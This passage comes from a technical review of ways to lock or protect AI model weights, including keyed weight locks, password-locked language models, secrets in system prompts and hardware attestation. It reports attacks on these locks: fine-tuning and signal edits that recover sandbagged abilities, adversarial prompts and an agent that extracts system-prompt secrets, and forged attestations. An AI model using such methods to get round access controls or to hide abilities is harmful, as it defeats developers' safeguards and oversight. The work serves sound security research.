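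Wang and colleagues also let a thief fine-tune on up to 20% of the data, and the thief reached at most 26.6% on CIFAR-10. This was a poor attack, since a thief with half as much data could already reach 78.5% with a sign-flipped network, and more by starting from random weights. The result therefore doesn't show whether the lock is strong, even though it looks much better than the results for earlier locks. Wang and colleagues did not consider attackers who exploit the rule for choosing the key, and they tested no models that generate text.

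ADALOC gives good protection in one situation, where a company starts from a model that anyone can download and adapts it to private data by changing only the key weights. The locked file then contains only public weights and zeros, so a thief gains nothing from it, and everything the company added is in the key. A developer that trained the whole model itself is less protected, because the file contains 95% of the weights it trained. The key is also no longer short. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, a key made up of 5% of the weights takes up 10 gigabytes, which the developer has to send to every customer and keep in protected hardware. Wang and colleagues put the secure memory typically available in such hardware at around 10 megabytes.

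### A secret direction for the signals

Yan's SpanKey leaves the weights alone and disturbs the signals passing between layers. The secret is a table B of m rows, each a list of d numbers, where d is the width of the layer. For every query, the user's software draws m random coefficients α and mixes the rows into a one-time key k = αB. The network then changes its internal signals h to

h′ = h ⊙ (1 + γ tanh(k)),

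where ⊙ means multiplying number by number, tanh keeps each change within limits and γ sets its strength. Every valid key lies in the small m-dimensional space that the rows of B span. A random key almost entirely misses it. With m = 16 and d = 768, the width of the small GPT-2 language model, about 98% of a random key's energy lies outside that space on average.

Training a network with valid keys turned out to be insufficient. On CIFAR-10 the network scored 90.4% with valid keys, 90.1% with wrong ones and 81.8% with none. Nothing in its training penalised good answers under a wrong key, so it had learned to ignore the disturbance. Yan fixed this by adding an extra "reject" class and training the network to choose it whenever the key is wrong:

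total error = error on the true class with a valid key + λ · error on the reject class with a wrong key,

with λ = 0.1. The network then scored 90.3% with valid keys and 0% with wrong keys or none, because it rejected every picture. When Yan replaced the secret space with independent random keys, the effect vanished, since valid and invalid keys then came from the same distribution and training had nothing to tell them apart by.

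The method also works on language models if the training is changed. Yan trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to give every word an equal chance when there is no key. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. GPT-2's perplexity was 14.8 with a valid key, 38,358 with a wrong key and 42,263 with no key. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 word pieces, so its predictions without a key were close to random.

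Yan then compared a thief who fine-tunes the stolen network with one who starts from random weights on the same data, a comparison most designers of locks leave out. The test used MNIST digits and a network that scores 99.0% with a valid key. The thief, who knew nothing about B, removed the reject class and retrained only the last layer.

| Labelled digits | Locked copy, fine-tuned | Random weights | Gain from the locked copy |
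|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.9% | 64.8% | 33.1 points |
| 100 | 98.7% | 72.3% | 26.4 points |
| 500 | 98.8% | 88.9% | 9.9 points |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 93.4% | 5.6 points |
| 5,000 | 99.1% | 96.9% | 2.2 points |

With 50 digits, about five of each kind, the thief came within about one point of an authorised user's accuracy. The working model would have raised this thief's accuracy by 34 points and the locked one raised it by 33, so the lock gave almost no protection. The same file had scored 0.9% when run without a key. The gain shrinks further down the table only because MNIST is so easy that a thief with more digits no longer needs the file. Yan concludes that SpanKey cannot withstand a leak of the weights together with a little labelled data, and suggests using it behind a service that limits and monitors queries.

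In another of Yan's attacks, the thief kept only the first layer of the network and trained a new classifier on its output, using 50 digits. The classifier was 58.8% accurate, which is worse than with random weights. A researcher who ran only this test would have wrongly concluded that the stolen file was worthless.

The secret is also fragile because anyone who knows B can make a key with any coefficients. Random coefficients scored 99.2% on MNIST, and a long search for better ones gained almost nothing. Any m linearly independent one-time keys span the same space as the rows of B, so an eavesdropper who has seen 16 such keys for a layer with m = 16 can produce every other key for that layer without knowing B.

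### Tiered Language Models

All these locks aim to make the whole model useless without the key. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (June 2026), El Feghali, Patel and colleagues proposed the Tiered Language Model, in which the key unlocks only some additional abilities. The developer publishes a language model that works normally for everyone and hides these abilities in the same weights. An authorised user unlocks them by using a secret key to rearrange about 5% of the weights.

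The key is a list of swaps. Some exchange a neuron in one layer with a neuron in another, along with the weights that lead into and out of each. Others exchange attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier words. For the model with 180 million parameters, one key consists of 878 neuron swaps and two head swaps. The swaps move weights without changing their values, and applying the key takes about a thousandth of a second.

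Swapping parts of a finished model damages it. When El Feghali and colleagues made random swaps affecting 5% of the published model Qwen-3-8B, its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. So the developer has to choose the key before training and train both arrangements together from the start.

Call the swappable weights S and all the others R. Let ℓ_pub be the error of the public arrangement in predicting the next word of ordinary English text, and ℓ_key the error of the keyed arrangement on the same text. During the main training, the two groups of weights follow different gradients, a gradient being the direction in which a small change affects the error most:

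- S follows ∇ℓ_key
- R follows ½∇ℓ_pub + ½∇ℓ_key

The public model's error does not affect S, so the public model has to learn to predict well using R, whatever S contains. The developer can later store private abilities in S without making the public model worse.

In the private training that follows, the developer freezes R and adjusts only S, so as to minimise

error of the keyed model on the private data + β · KL(old public model ‖ new public model),

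with β = 0.1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new public model's predictions have moved from the old ones on ordinary text. The first term teaches the keyed model the private material, and the second penalises any change that an ordinary user would notice.

El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters and tested three kinds of private ability. They first trained the keyed arrangement of the larger model on four billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Spanish. Its predictions of Spanish improved steadily while its English stayed the same, and the public arrangement did not improve at Spanish at all. They then taught the larger model to follow instructions. The keyed arrangement's win rate, as judged by a separate AI model, rose from about 50% to above 85%, while the public arrangement's fell to about 15%. Finally, they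 trained the smaller model to memorise 400 facts about invented people, such as their salaries and hobbies. It recalled all of the facts with the key and none without it.

One model can also have several levels of access. The smaller model had three keys, for German, Turkish and Spanish, and each level included the ones below it. The public model's English hardly changed. Training the keyed arrangement at every step would double the computation, but training it at every twentieth step adds only 5% and works nearly as well. The public model also needs about 6% more training steps to become as good as an ordinary one.

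El Feghali and colleagues attacked the smaller model in three ways to extract the invented facts. In the fine-tuning attack, the thief knows the facts about half of the people and trains the public arrangement on them, hoping to recover the facts about the other half. They compared this with the same training on an ordinary model and on a tiered model that had never been trained on the facts. All three models learned the known half quickly, but none recalled any facts from the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. This comparison properly measures how much the locked copy helps the thief, and it showed no advantage in this attack.

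This result is much narrower than it may seem. One invented person's salary has no connection with another's, so fine-tuning has no general pattern to pick up. The parts of a language or a dangerous skill are related, so a few examples can bring back the rest. El Feghali and colleagues contrast their result with models that need a password in the prompt, which a little fine-tuning can unlock, but the experiments on those models concerned skills rather than unrelated facts. A more relevant test would fine-tune the public arrangement of the Spanish model on a small amount of Spanish, do the same with the tiered model from before its private training, and compare how quickly they learn. El Feghali and colleagues did not report such a test for Spanish or for following instructions.

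In the partial-key attack, the thief knows some of the correct swaps. Recall stayed close to zero until the thief had more than 90% of them, and then rose steeply. On this measure the key behaves much more like a cipher's than the pixel-shuffling key does, since a nearly correct pixel-shuffling key gives nearly full accuracy. But the thief could instead test the model on ordinary English, which everybody has in unlimited amounts and which joint training made the correctly keyed model good at. If the model's English gets slightly better with each correct swap near the end of a search, the thief can find the key step by step without any private data. Nobody has yet shown whether it does, and El Feghali and colleagues list a structured search for the swaps among the attacks they have not tried.

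The remaining attack searches the weights for traces of private training. Swappable neurons tend to have smaller weights than the others. A simple program given the number of swappable neurons could use this to identify them with an F1 score of 0.54, where 1 would mean finding every one with no false alarms. This gives a thief a list of neurons to concentrate on, but it doesn't reveal which neuron to swap with which, and there are still far too many possible pairings to try. El Feghali and colleagues offer no proof of security, and they caution that larger models might leak in new ways.

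Replacing a key takes far more work here than it does with encryption, because the developer trained the weights for one set of swaps and would have to train the model again. As with encryption, replacing the key would not affect copies people have already downloaded. The key for a model with 100 billion parameters would take up an estimated 266 kilobytes.

### Withholding a part of the model

A simpler way to withhold an ability from a published model is to leave it out of the file. The developer can train the ability into an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and give the adapter only to authorised users. El Feghali and colleagues taught Spanish to an adapter with 1% as many weights as the model, and it learned about as well as their keyed arrangement did. With this approach, the published file contains no trace of the private training, so a thief gains nothing from it, whatever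 attack they try.

They prefer the key because it is much smaller. At 100 billion parameters, the adapter would take up 1.9 gigabytes, about 7,000 times as much as the key. They also argue that a single model is easier to serve to many users than a model with several adapters, and that hidden adapters go against the spirit of open science because outside researchers cannot study them. These are advantages for some developers. For a dangerous ability, though, the key seems a worse choice than the adapter. It is not hard to send 1.9 gigabytes to a few trusted users, and publishing the ability in scrambled form is safe only if nobody ever works out how to unscramble it.

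Withholding an adapter protects only what the adapter adds. To protect the whole model, the developer has to withhold a part that the rest needs in order to work. ADALOC withholds the largest 5% of the weights. The developer could instead keep one layer on its own server and let users run the others, with their machines sending that layer's input to the server and getting back its output. The developer keeps control because it can stop responding at any time. But the model no longer works offline, and every word it generates has to wait for the network.

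A withheld piece also leaks through its own answers. Suppose the missing layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights, y = Wx, where x is a list of d numbers. The user's machine sees every x that goes in and every y that comes back. After d independent exchanges, the user can write the inputs as the columns of a square table X and the outputs as the columns of Y, and then calculate

W = Y X⁻¹,

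which is the withheld layer exactly. For d = 4,096, the exchanges needed to process about 3,000 words of text would normally be enough. The server could round its answers or add noise, which would make the copy less exact. A more complicated piece is harder to recover, but the exchanges still serve as training data for a replacement, and the user already has the rest of the model to train it with.

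In 2024, the Sentient Foundation and academic researchers proposed a standard format for this kind of control, called OML ("open, monetizable and loyal"). Anyone may download a model in this format, but to get good answers they need the owner's permission for each input, and the owner can charge for it or refuse. The proposal considers several ways to enforce this, including protected hardware and cryptography. To make a file that anyone can run offline but that is useless without fresh permission, developers would have to hide the permission check so well that nobody could remove it. There is no known efficient way to do this for a large model.

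The first practical version, OML 1.0, can detect unauthorized use but not prevent it. The owner trains secret pairs of questions and answers, called fingerprints, into each copy. If a company offers a suspiciously similar service, the owner can ask the secret questions and check for the expected answers. This can expose a customer who sells access without paying, but not a thief who runs the model in private, where the owner can't question it.

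## Language models that ask for a password

A developer can also make the key part of the conversation by training the model to answer well, or at all, only when the user includes a secret string with the question. Unlike the key of a Tiered Language Model, which rearranges the weights, this password is ordinary text, so it needs no special hardware or changes to the program that runs the model.

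### Training a model to expect a password

Most later work builds on the models that Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. The researchers hid abilities in these models to check whether safety testers' methods would find them, not to protect anything.

For programming, they took good answers from a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and poor ones from a Pythia model with 1 billion. If x is a problem and p the password, the training data consisted of two kinds of example:

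- x, followed by the weak model's answer
- p + x + p, followed by the strong model's answer

They then fine-tuned the DeepSeek model to predict the answers in both. The default password was an innocent sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" To teach the model to tell this password from other text, they put a wrong password, such as a chess opening or a remark about swordfish, into 80% of the examples with weak answers. The other 20% had no password.

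Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, did intend the password as access control. Without it, their model refuses protected questions instead of answering them badly. The key is a string of ten random tokens, which authorised users put in the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before a conversation. Each training example has a preferred answer and a rejected one. For a protected question with the key, the preferred answer is a detailed reply and the rejected one is a refusal. Without the key it is the other way round. The error is

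−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), with r(y) = β · log(f(y | q) / f₀(y | q)).

Here q is the question, with or without the key, f(y | q) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and f₀(y | q) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The constant β sets how strongly the comparison counts, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The error falls as the ratio f/f₀ for the preferred answer grows relative to the same ratio for the rejected answer.

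Liu and colleagues first used this to protect medical knowledge. Their 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 chose correctly between answering and refusing 99.8% of the time. In a second test, they protected facts about some of the authors in a collection of invented biographies. The same model chose correctly 94.8% of the time, but a model that answered every question would have scored 90.9%. The published precision and recall imply that the model answered about 43 of the 400 protected questions without the key, and that a smaller Llama 2 model answered about 69.

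Ten tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 can form about 2^150 different keys, far too many to guess. Liu and colleagues tried ten random wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every time. They concluded that the lock requires an exact match, but random guesses cannot show that. The pixel-shuffling lock also resists random keys, yet a nearly correct key restores almost normal performance. A better test would have been to try the right key with one or two tokens changed.

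### Stolen weights

A thief who can fine-tune the model hardly needs the password. Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and mathematics by fine-tuning on a single worked solution. They took these solutions from GPT-4, and a thief might likewise take them from another model. Recovering the ability to answer multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer teaches the model less than a full solution does.

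One worked solution cannot teach a weak model to program, so nearly all the recovered ability must already have been in the weights file. By the test of equivalence, the locked copy is almost as useful to this thief as the unlocked weights.

Giving each subject its own password did not help much, because fine-tuning on one subject usually unlocked the others too. Building the lock in from the start of training helped somewhat. In a small model trained on an artificial task, undoing that lock took two to four times as many examples, but the number was still small.

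The lock is harder to remove when nobody can supply good examples. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training rewards the correct ones. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked poorly for mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia, because the model almost never produced a correct solution to reward. A thief might face the same difficulty with a skill that no available model or person can demonstrate, but most thieves would want skills for which examples are easy to find.

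Later work suggests that so little training is enough because the lock turns an ability off but leaves it intact. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, altered a few signals inside eleven password-locked models while they ran, without retraining them. This recovered 94% to 101% of the difference in accuracy between the locked and unlocked states. In the model they examined most closely, accuracy stayed low until the alteration reached a certain size and then rose steeply. But to find the right alteration, Le and colleagues compared the model's signals with and without the password, and a thief who had the password would not need the attack. They suggest that a few honest answers could be used instead of the password.

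Their edit failed against circuit-breaking, which is further training that disrupts the model's internal signals when a locked subject comes up. Other methods do better against it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised one circuit-broken Mistral model to between 55% and 58% accuracy, though a related model reached only 29% to 34%. Fine-tuning was less effective on two Mistral models that had only a password lock, reaching between 18% and 39%, so a few demonstrations are not always enough. But putting five worked examples in the prompt brought those two models to 58% and 51% without changing their weights.

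### Users who can only send queries

Anyone with query access can put worked examples in a prompt, so a password lock can fail even while the weights are safe. An ordinary password check, run by a program outside the model, does not have this weakness. The program compares what the user typed with its own record of the password, usually a scrambled form called a hash. If one character is wrong, the check fails, whatever else the user wrote. The program can also limit the number of attempts and finish the check before the model receives the question.

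A model trained to require a password has only learned that good answers tend to follow a certain string. Other text can lead it to the same answers, and more training can remove this dependence. A software check of the password is exact but, like an API key, does not protect against someone who has stolen the weights.

Liu and colleagues argue against an external access-control module because a model that knows both public and protected information may mix them in one answer. The module would then have to withhold the whole answer, including the harmless part. This is a fair objection to filtering answers, but it is not a reason to have the model check the password. A separate program can check the password and then either tell the model what the user may see or send the question to a different model.

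Some developers might skip the special training and write the password and the secret into the system prompt, with an instruction to reveal the secret only to users who give the password. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tests this in 500 invented scenarios. In each, one request contains the right password and another has a wrong one or none. The paper then repeats the test with a fixed adversarial text wrapped around the requests.

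| Model | Invalid requests refused | Valid requests granted | Invalid refused, adversarial | Valid granted, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 83.4% | 100% | 37.8% |
| o3 | 100% | 90.2% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 95.4% | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 94.8% | 40.4% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.4% | 58.4% | 50.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 94.4% | 92.6% | 15.0% | 90.0% |

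A few lines of ordinary code to check the password would score 100% in every column. Without an attack, GPT-4o refused about one in six users who had the right password. Under attack, it refused most users who had the right password, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the secret to most users who lacked it. Sam and colleagues checked only for the secret's exact text, so they counted a correct paraphrase as a failure and missed paraphrased leaks. Letting models reason before answering tended to make them better at granting valid requests but worse at refusing invalid ones, and the written reasoning often contained the secret.

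All these models are now old. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) reused the test on six small models and trained them to follow instructions in their reasoning as well as their answers. The training raised a score for keeping passwords and secrets out of the text by 22 percentage points on average, and by 52 in the best case, though some models became less useful.

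The newest evidence on leading models concerns keeping a secret, which is easier than deciding who may have it. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026), an AI agent under human direction tried to extract a 16-character code from the system prompts of 363 models. It succeeded with 296, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, and could not test another 17. It failed with the other 50, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The best models have clearly improved, although others might still succeed where this agent failed. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues advise developers to keep secrets out of system prompts and to enforce important rules with exact checks outside the model.

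A model can also give away a secret without stating it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight models to protect a number, and the models refused all 160 direct requests for it. But the number slightly changed their answers to unrelated questions. The researchers used those answers to recover every two-digit number they tested from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit numbers from Claude. For eight-digit numbers, they got at most 41% of the digits right, so a long random password would be much safer than a short PIN.

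Trying harder to hide a secret can also reveal it. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) describes a test in which models wrote stories while keeping a word secret, and a guesser chose between that word and another. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the stories, the guesser was right 78% of the time. Telling the model to avoid all associations with the word cut this to 25%, but reversing each guess would then have identified the secret word 75% of the time.

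These leaks affect passwords that the developer puts in the prompt. A password trained into the weights, as in SudoLM, avoids them. A software check also avoids them, because the model never needs to see the password.

### Customers who share the password

SudoLM has one fixed key for all authorised users. If a customer posts it online, anyone who can query the model can use it, and the developer cannot tell from the key who leaked it. As with a Tiered Language Model, changing the key requires retraining the model, and copies already handed out still accept the old key. With ordinary accounts, each customer has a separate login, and the provider can cancel one without affecting the rest.

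*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) describes a system for companies that want to sell abilities such as mathematics or programming separately. The model has all the abilities and does not check a password. When a customer logs in, the provider's software looks up which abilities they have paid for and attaches an adapter for each of the others. Each adapter is trained to make the model refuse questions that need that ability. Four abilities require only four adapters, whereas a separate model for every combination would require training 15 models.

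To train an adapter, He and colleagues look for small disturbances of the model's internal signals that make it most likely to answer a forbidden question, then train the adapter to refuse despite them. Simply adding several adapters together made the model refuse everything, so they cap the combined strength. If ΔW_i is the change that adapter i makes to a layer's weights, the combined change ΔW must satisfy

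‖ΔW‖ ≤ τ · max_i ‖ΔW_i‖,

where ‖·‖ measures how much a set of weights can amplify its input, and τ is a constant, 0.8 in one of their models. If the sum is too large, the software scales it down.

Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored zero on the locked abilities in ordinary use. Under the strongest attack, prompts got past Locket 3% to 5% of the time and past a password lock 68% to 97% of the time. He and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no word of refusal, such as "sorry", so some of these replies may have been useless. They also trained Locket to resist attacks but trained the password lock only to refuse, so much of the difference may come from that training and not from removing the password. Locket also weakens the abilities that customers have paid to unlock. He and colleagues report a loss of at most 7%, by which they mean percentage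 points. In the worst case, Llama 3's mathematics score fell from 28% to 21%, a drop of a quarter.

He and colleagues say that Locket prevents users from sharing credentials because the model has no password. A customer can still lend someone their login, but the provider can watch for unusual use and close the account.

Locket assumes that users can only send queries. The Locket paper acknowledges that earlier researchers reactivated locked abilities by fine-tuning the weights. A thief who copied Locket's main model would not need to fine-tune it, because the refusals are in adapters that the thief could leave off. A provider that uses Locket therefore has to guard its weights as closely as it would without Locket.

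## Releasing the key only to verified hardware

A trusted execution environment is supposed to hide the key and the plaintext weights from the machine's owner, even while the model is running. The developer encrypts the weights in the ordinary way, hands over the ciphertext, and releases the data key only after the machine's processor has proved what software will receive it.

The isolated area is often a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one). The processor keeps the operating system out of this area, encrypts whatever the area stores in the memory chips, and disables the debugging tools that would let an administrator watch the program. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes how to run a model this way. The design assumes an attacker may control everything outside the isolated area, including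 the network and the storage.

### From switching on to decrypting the weights

Suppose a bank runs a developer's model on its own server. The server holds the encrypted weights and a loader, the program that decrypts and runs them. The loader contains no secrets, because anyone at the bank can reverse-engineer its file.

When the server starts, the processor checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. The start-up code also records a hash of each piece of software before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if one bit of the software changes. A common method folds all the hashes into a single number, the measurement M:

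M_new = H(M_old ‖ H(software)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The final value depends on every piece of software and on the order in which they started. If the bank alters the loader, M comes out different, and nobody can feasibly write a different loader with the same M.

The loader then generates a temporary pair of keys, a public key p and a private key that never leaves the isolated area. The processor signs a report containing M, its firmware version and p, using an attestation key that only it should hold. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the attestation key.

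The loader sends the signed report and the wrapped data key to the developer's key-release service. The service checks the certificate and the signature, looks for M on its list of approved values, and makes sure that the firmware is recent and debugging is off. If everything is in order, it has the data key k unwrapped and sends back

E_p(k),

the data key encrypted under the temporary public key. The bank's network carries all these messages, but the bank cannot decrypt the last one. It also cannot swap in a public key of its own, because the processor's signature would no longer match the report. The loader recovers k and decrypts the weights inside the isolated area.

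Attestation normally happens only at start-up, so withdrawing permission does not stop a copy that is already running unless the approved loader has to renew its permission at intervals.

### Graphics processors and the links between them

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate devices, so the protection has to cover them too. NVIDIA has published few details of how its GPUs do this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together the process for the H100 GPU from patents, driver code and intercepted messages.

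NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each GPU at the factory. At start-up, the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key. Software in the protected virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates from that key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate instead of the driver's, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It also checks with NVIDIA's online service whether any of the certificates have been revoked. The GPU then sends a signed report with 64 records of its firmware and settings. The software compares these with the values NVIDIA has approved, and any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

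The virtual machine and the GPU also agree on session keys. After decrypting the weights file, the virtual machine re-encrypts the weights with a session key and places them in unprotected memory. The GPU then reads them and decrypts them into its own protected memory.

Gu and colleagues then looked for leaks. An administrator can normally read many of a GPU's control registers. Switching on the protection cut the share of addresses that returned a non-zero value from 7.94% to 0.02%. NVIDIA has not explained what the remaining 1,042 addresses are for. The driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU but not most of the accompanying labels, so an administrator could follow the commands' progress and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some. None of the leaks exposed weights, but Gu and colleagues could not assess the main route applications use to send data to the GPU, because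 NVIDIA keeps that software closed-source.

A large model also has to be split across several GPUs. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts neither its memory nor its direct links to other GPUs, so H100s must exchange data through the host to keep it protected. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both, and NVIDIA supports up to eight linked GPUs in one protected system. Eight Blackwell B200 GPUs have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory in total, enough for a trillion weights at one byte each.

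Not all AI chips offer this. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and elsiejang1 reported in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's did not yet support it. The essay points out that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them.

### What the protection costs

The slowdown is small if engineers configure the system well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same workloads on one machine with the protection on and off. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells such systems. For a model with 229 billion parameters, the protection cut output by about 1.5% on four B200 GPUs and 3% on eight.

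Standard software can lose 30% to 40% of its output speed to encryption. The main processor sends the GPU its work in small jobs, and the encrypted command channel adds about 12 millionths of a second to each. In one test, each step of text generation took about 185 jobs. The delays added 2.3 thousandths of a second to a step that had taken 4.5 thousandths, which cut output by a third. Bundling the jobs together removes most of this delay. Standard software also tends to make the GPU wait while the system encrypts each new word on its way back. A software patch fixed that problem.

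Training slows down more, by about 10% to 13% on eight GPUs, because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data. Loading the weights is also slower. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes per second into a protected GPU, compared with 51.6 without protection. If a trillion one-byte weights are divided among eight GPUs that load at the same time, each GPU takes about 36 seconds to load its share instead of 2.4. They did not measure how long attestation takes.

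NVIDIA's own tests gave similar results. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that protection reduced the output of a 397-billion-parameter model on newer B300 GPUs by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the workload. Few developers would give up the protection to avoid that loss.

### Closed models on customers' own machines

Companies already sell this arrangement. In August 2025, Google released its Gemini models for use on customers' premises, with the protection available on both main processors and GPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2025). SC Media listed several Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early adopters. By May 2026, Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell servers with Blackwell GPUs, and NVIDIA had announced that SpaceXAI would bring its latest models to Dell's customers in the same way. According to DataCentreNews UK, SpaceXAI's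 Grok will be available either fully on the customer's premises or in hybrid form.

Smaller companies use it too. ElevenLabs runs its speech models on customers' servers using software from Fortanix, which releases the keys only after both the main processor and the GPU have passed attestation. The speech company Deepgram also works with Fortanix, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

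One version of Google's product runs with no connection to the outside world. It cannot contact a key-release service on the developer's premises, so that service, or some other means of unlocking the weights, must be at the customer's site. The developer can then no longer refuse the key remotely.

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, a new open format for the release conditions, stores them beside the encrypted model. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* explains how a single changed measurement can change the decision to release a key. The format has not yet been proven in practice. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that the format's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips.

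### What the guarantee leaves out

Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, staff who run the host machine, storage, network or data centre should not be able to read weights, keys or working memory "through normal platform control". They can still switch the machine off. The guarantee does not cover vulnerable code in the program that runs the model, a compromised key-release administrator, side channels or physical attack.

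Attestation identifies the approved program but cannot show that it is safe. If an attacker crafts a request that makes the loader reveal its memory, the attacker gets the weights even though M still matches the approved value. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend letting all parties inspect the loader's source code and keeping as little other software as possible in the isolated area. They also recommend a reproducible build, which turns the same source code into an identical file every time. Each party can then build the loader and check that nobody has added anything to the version in use.

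After fixing a flaw in the loader, the developer also needs to remove the old version's measurement from the approved list. The old version still produces genuine attestations, so an attacker could otherwise start it, receive the key and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "bring your own vulnerable enclave".

An intruder could also attack the key-release service. Running the service in the developer's account with the cloud company that hosts the model is convenient, but an intruder who takes over the administrator's login can edit the policy, give themselves permission to decrypt, and download the weights without attacking any chip. The cloud company could also bypass the policy. A developer that runs the service on its own machines avoids both problems but has to write the attestation checks itself, and a mistake in them could let a forged report through.

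The strictest option is to generate the key inside the isolated area and never let it out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's 2024 report on securing weights requires this for its two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. They also suggest that, for especially risky models, the key-release service stay offline except when a model needs to start.

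### Spying from the same machine

A side channel is an indirect trace of what a program is doing, such as the time an operation takes. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used side channels to recover users' prompts from virtual machines protected by TDX, Intel's system for isolating a whole virtual machine. The attack required control of the host's software but no physical access. The prompts leaked while the main processor was converting text into tokens, so protecting the GPU did not prevent the leak. Intel's threat model excludes such side channels. In November 2025 the researchers warned companies that rely on this kind of hardware for private AI, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

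TDXRay's main result concerns prompts, which are a much smaller target than the weights of a large model. The attack also recovered a secret key from a version of AES that researchers commonly use to test side channels. That version looks up values in tables, which the AES circuits in modern processors do not need to do, so a carefully written loader should avoid this leak by using those circuits. However, a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that did extract model weights through a side channel in encrypted memory.

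### Attacks with cheap hardware

In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published three physical attacks called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a small device fitted between a memory module and the motherboard to exploit the relatively weak encryption that server processors apply to their memory. Intel's earlier desktop chips had used stronger encryption, but it covered only 512 megabytes, and Intel accepted weaker encryption to protect up to a terabyte.

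The Battering RAM attack needed a device that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work. It broke into memory protected by SGX, an older Intel system that isolates single programs. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) reports that on AMD machines, the researchers got a virtual machine with a back door to pass attestation as genuine.

The WireTap attack extracted an Intel machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, using second-hand parts that cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), said the key lets a hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while reading the data. Both attacks worked only on machines with DDR4 memory, an older type.

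TEE.fail extended the results to current servers with DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, again spent less than $1,000 on equipment, compared with about $170,000 reported in earlier work. The attack takes about three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel, according to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. The server's owner already has that control.

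Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had every security update. Because TDX and SGX rely on the same Intel component for attestation, one stolen key let them forge reports for both. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, and passed the checks while running an AI application with no protection. On AMD's newest processors, they recovered a program's signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine, which breaks the virtual machine's secrecy but does not forge an attestation.

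A forged attestation is especially serious for a model's developer because the key-release service would send the data key to an unprotected computer, whose owner could then decrypt the whole file. If the developer accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can extract the attestation key from a server they bought and use it to forge an attestation that unlocks weights meant for someone else's server.

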